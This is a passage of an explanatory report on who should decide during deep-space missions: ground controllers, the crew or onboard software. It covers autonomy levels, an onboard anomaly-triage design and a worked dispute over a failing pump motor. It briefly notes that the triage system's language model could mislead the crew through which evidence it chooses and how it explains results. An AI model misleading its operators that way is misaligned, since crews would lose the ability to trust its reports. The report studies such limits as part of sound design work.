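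These requirements ensure that an astronaut can override the software and a flight controller can send a command, but they don't specify who should decide when the astronaut and controller disagree. NASA also requires the spacecraft to survive at least one inadvertent action by any operator, on board or on Earth, but that requirement doesn't cover a deliberate decision based on a wrong forecast.

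NASA has also yet to define some of the requirements for Mars. The rules allow the crew to depend on Earth for slow hazards if a spacecraft is there to take them home. That makes sense near the Moon, but on the way to Mars, according to Vera, getting back takes about a year once the crew is three or four weeks into the trip.

### Three ways to divide the authority

#### Ground authority except in emergencies

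This position stays closest to present practice. Vera's plan for what NASA calls Earth-independent operations is similar, with FDIR, the crew and the ground all responding to faults on the station, around the Moon and at Mars. But on the station, controllers diagnose urgent problems and guide the crew through repairs in real time. At Mars, the crew and onboard systems would have to diagnose urgent problems and guide repairs themselves, while the ground would "manage everything that is not urgent".

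The main argument for letting the ground decide is its knowledge. In *Information Systems for Crew-Led Operations Beyond Low-Earth Orbit*, McTigue, Panontin and colleagues estimate that the average flight controller on duty for the station has 12 years of relevant experience, including more than seven at a console. No astronaut could have that much experience with every system.

Letting the crew decide in an emergency and the ground decide otherwise is hard to apply if the two sides disagree about whether there is an emergency. Suppose the onboard AI predicts that a pump will fail in 40 minutes, while the ground expects it to last ten days. The crew is in charge if the AI is right, and the ground is in charge if its own estimate is right, so the rule can't determine who decides until the dispute is settled.

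One solution is to use the earliest credible forecast to determine who is in charge, but leave the choice of action to them. "Credible" would have to be defined before the flight. Otherwise, a predictor with many false alarms would keep taking decisions away from the people best able to recognise those alarms as false.

#### Crew authority with advice from the ground

The crew has the newest data, can inspect the equipment and will live with the result. Before Earth goes silent, it also needs practice at deciding alone. McTigue, Parisi and colleagues note in *Extreme Problem Solving* that current training encourages crews to follow the ground's procedures to the letter, which seems poor preparation for deciding alone.

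However, a crew of about four would have to do work that now takes more than 80 experts, often without the data those experts use, because it may not be available on board. McTigue, Parisi and colleagues also argue that artificial intelligence can't simply reproduce mission control's experience inside the spacecraft. They wrote before today's language models, so they may have underestimated what software could contribute, but no flight evidence yet shows that newer software fills the gap.

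According to McTigue and colleagues, the trainee controllers in the 2013 ammonia simulation postponed restarting the failed data unit because of a gap in knowledge. They were training to specialise in one system, whereas an astronaut on the way to Mars would have to look after many.

A crew with the authority to decide can also end up deferring to the predictor without anyone noticing. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 43% of the students who used an automated aid accepted its wrong diagnosis. A crew whose only evidence of a failure is the prediction may approve whatever the predictor recommends, so the case for crew authority is much stronger when the crew has made its own measurement.

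The crew may also be split up. The NASA plan that McBrayer and colleagues studied puts two astronauts on the surface of Mars for 30 days while two remain in orbit. From the sample landing site, direct contact lasts just under eight hours at a time, with gaps of nearly 17 hours, though other satellites might fill some of them. A flight rule would therefore have to name a person, because "the crew decides" is too vague.

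#### Onboard authority for limited, reversible actions

Software can act within seconds at any hour. NASA's software engineering handbook advises designers to consider cases where the crew is absent or incapacitated, and in those cases neither of the other two positions works for an urgent fault.

Baker and Phillips (2025), in *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy*, propose a scale for how much a spacecraft may do by itself:

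| Level | What the onboard software may do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Put the spacecraft into a safe mode |
| 1 | Report its view of the spacecraft's condition, with little or no power to act |
| 2 | Identify faults, forecast risks and propose responses, which people have to start |
| 3 | Act on faults and risks without the ground's approval |
| 4 | Make and carry out plans for the mission, and report them |
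| 5 | Set the mission's aims and plans itself, with occasional oversight |

An onboard predictor that only advises would fit Level 2. If it could switch off a pump, it would be at Level 3 for that action.

The scale is useful for describing who decides, but it doesn't establish who should. Baker and Phillips wrote it for satellites, mainly to help explain autonomy to lawmakers, officials and the public. It doesn't account for a crew, so "without the ground's approval" leaves open whether an astronaut has to agree. It also treats forecasting as a step before independent action, but Orion's flight computers reset themselves without approval and have no documented ability to forecast failures. A spacecraft can be at different levels for different jobs.

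The strongest objection to onboard authority is that even a small action can destroy evidence. In *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, which studies an imagined uncrewed mission to Neptune, Castano, Vaquero and colleagues (2021) warn that onboard software may change the spacecraft's state before the ground has the information that prompted the change, and may hide anomalies by doing so. In one of their scenarios, power use rises unexpectedly during an engine burn, and the fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR) software interrupts a camera observation to compensate. If the rise was an early sign of a failing part, reducing the load could make that sign harder to see.

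Castano and colleagues propose displays that show what the software did and why. They tried mock-ups with operators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and judged them suitable, which is encouraging but preliminary. However, a record of what the software did can't supply a reading that its action prevented. An action labeled "reversible" also may not be, since a worn motor might not start again after the software switches it off.

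#### Matching authority to the action

A mission could use all three arrangements for different actions. Software could carry out a short list of safing steps that engineers approved before the flight. The crew could decide whatever can't wait for Earth, and decide everything during a blackout.

When the link works and there is plenty of time, the ground should usually decide, because it has more people, more test records and no need to hurry. However, the crew would have to do the repair and could override the automation, so the ground couldn't easily force its view on them. A reasonable rule would be to follow the ground's verdict unless the crew gives a reason not to, preferably an observation that the ground lacked. Nobody seems to have tested this rule against the alternatives.

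### A triage system with limited powers

*Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher, 2026) describes onboard software for working out what an alarm means. The design divides the work so that no single program can collect the evidence, judge it and act on it.

A language model talks to the crew, proposes which evidence from a fixed list to collect next, and passes requests to other programs. It can't set the confidence in any diagnosis or approve its own requests. A separate program keeps the official record of the vehicle's state, which contains the possible causes, their ranking, and the source, time, place and quality of each piece of evidence. Diagnostic software works out the ranking.

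The design also separates gathering information from operating the spacecraft:

| | Gathering information | Operating the spacecraft |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Ask an astronaut about a smell, or send a robot to take a measurement | Restart a data unit or isolate a power line |
| Who proposes it | The language model, from the fixed list | The software offers approved procedures, and the crew chooses |
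| What it needs | A check of permissions and safety limits, and sometimes confirmation | The crew's authorization, except for pre-approved safing |

If nobody is on board, only reversible actions that people have authorized in advance can run automatically. The ground can review the log and give advice when its messages get through. The design gives authority to the crew and a little to the onboard AI, and the ground has no veto.

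The record shows whether a measurement found nothing, failed, or was never made, which would have helped in several of the earlier cases. In the record, a clean reading in one place also doesn't count as proof that the whole cabin is safe.

Preventing the language model from changing the confidence figures is sensible, because a fluent explanation then can't raise them. But the model still selects what to look for and how to explain the result, so it could mislead the crew without changing a figure. Tests can also affect the equipment. For example, running a motor faster to hear whether its bearing grinds also wears the bearing. Any test that changes the equipment should need the same approval as a repair.

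#### What the prototype showed

Lopez-Francos and colleagues built a prototype and tested it on a version of the 2015 ammonia alarm, triggered by artificial telemetry. A small talking robot asked the crew about irritation, haze and odd equipment behaviour, while the software rejected sending a person into the suspect area. A second robot drove to a mock equipment rack, took a picture and returned a simulated gas reading that showed no ammonia. The diagnostic software then moved an instrument fault to the top of its list of possible causes. With the crew's approval, another program reset the mock instrument, and a separate simulated reading confirmed the absence of ammonia.

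The run showed that the parts could work together from start to finish, but the researchers acknowledge that it did not show that a crew would diagnose faults more accurately or make better decisions. The simulated readings pointed to a false alarm, so the run didn't test how the system would cope with a real leak.

The researchers have not yet tested missing, delayed or conflicting evidence. A ground team that disagreed with the onboard ranking would test all three well. The scenario also involved a fault that already existed. For a disputed forecast, the record would need to include the predicted range of failure dates and the latest time to decide.

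### One dispute from warning to closure

The experience of controllers, the helicopter cases and these proposals suggest a way to handle a dispute. No crew has used the whole sequence.

| Step | Practice or proposal? |
|---|---|
| Make the equipment safe if delay is dangerous | Practice on the space station |
| Agree who may send commands | Practice for airliners after a collision warning, but a proposal for a disputed forecast |
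| Exchange raw data as well as verdicts | Sending telemetry is practice, and having each side write its forecast separately is a proposal |
| Look for a cue that separates the explanations | Practice in mission control |
| Choose the least irreversible action | A proposal as a general rule |
| Set a deadline and a default | Practice for cabin air leaks, but a proposal for a disputed forecast |
| Record the outcome | Keeping records is practice, and opening every suspect part in flight is a proposal |

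The motor from the earlier examples drives cooling pump A on a ship 22 light-minutes from Earth. The motor's sensor read 1.00 ampere a month ago and reads 1.45 now, and the motor counts as failed at 1.60. From the same readings, the onboard predictor forecasts failure in three days and the ground forecasts it in ten. The ship also has a pump B and one spare motor.

In the first hour, the crew doesn't need to shut anything down, because nothing will overheat today. It checks that pump B works and splits the running time between the pumps. That may slow the wear, but the crew keeps the original 42-hour deadline in case it doesn't. The commander tells Earth that only the crew will command the pumps until the dispute is over. If there is no agreement by hour 42, the crew will stop pump A and rely on pump B, which keeps the spare in its box and leaves pump A available for an emergency.

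In the first exchange, the crew sends a list of recent commands and repairs and the full recording of the motor's current, not just the samples in the routine telemetry. The engineers write down their own analysis before they open the predictor's. In their reply, which arrives nearly five hours after the warning, they repeat the forecast of ten days but point out that both forecasts depend on a single current sensor.

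The crew checks the suspect motor's current sensor with a separate portable meter at the power supply. The meter should also read about 1.45 amperes if the sensor is right, and less if it has drifted. Both sides record these expectations before the test, and the crew tries the meter on a healthy motor to make sure it works. On the suspect motor, it reads 1.30 amperes.

So the sensor reads 0.15 amperes too high, but the motor is wearing out as well. If the sensor was accurate a month ago, the true current has risen by 0.01 amperes a day:

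(1.60 − 1.30) ÷ 0.01 = 30 days

Both forecasts were too short. If the crew had fitted the spare at the first warning, the new motor would also have seemed to draw too much current.

The crew decides to keep the motor, share the work between the pumps and take a meter reading every day. The old default no longer makes sense, so the two sides agree that the crew will replace the motor when the meter reads 1.50 amperes, which should be in about 20 days. The crew will follow this new default if a blackout begins before then.

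**Closing the dispute.** The crew records both forecasts, the meter readings and the reasons for the decision, and marks the current sensor as faulty. The predictor's forecasts for this motor go back to shadow mode until it has reliable data again. If the motor lasts beyond the 72 hours, the warning counts as a false alarm, but the record should also show that the predictor was right about the wear. Even if the crew and the ground agree, the case stays open until the motor is removed and someone opens it to inspect the bearing.
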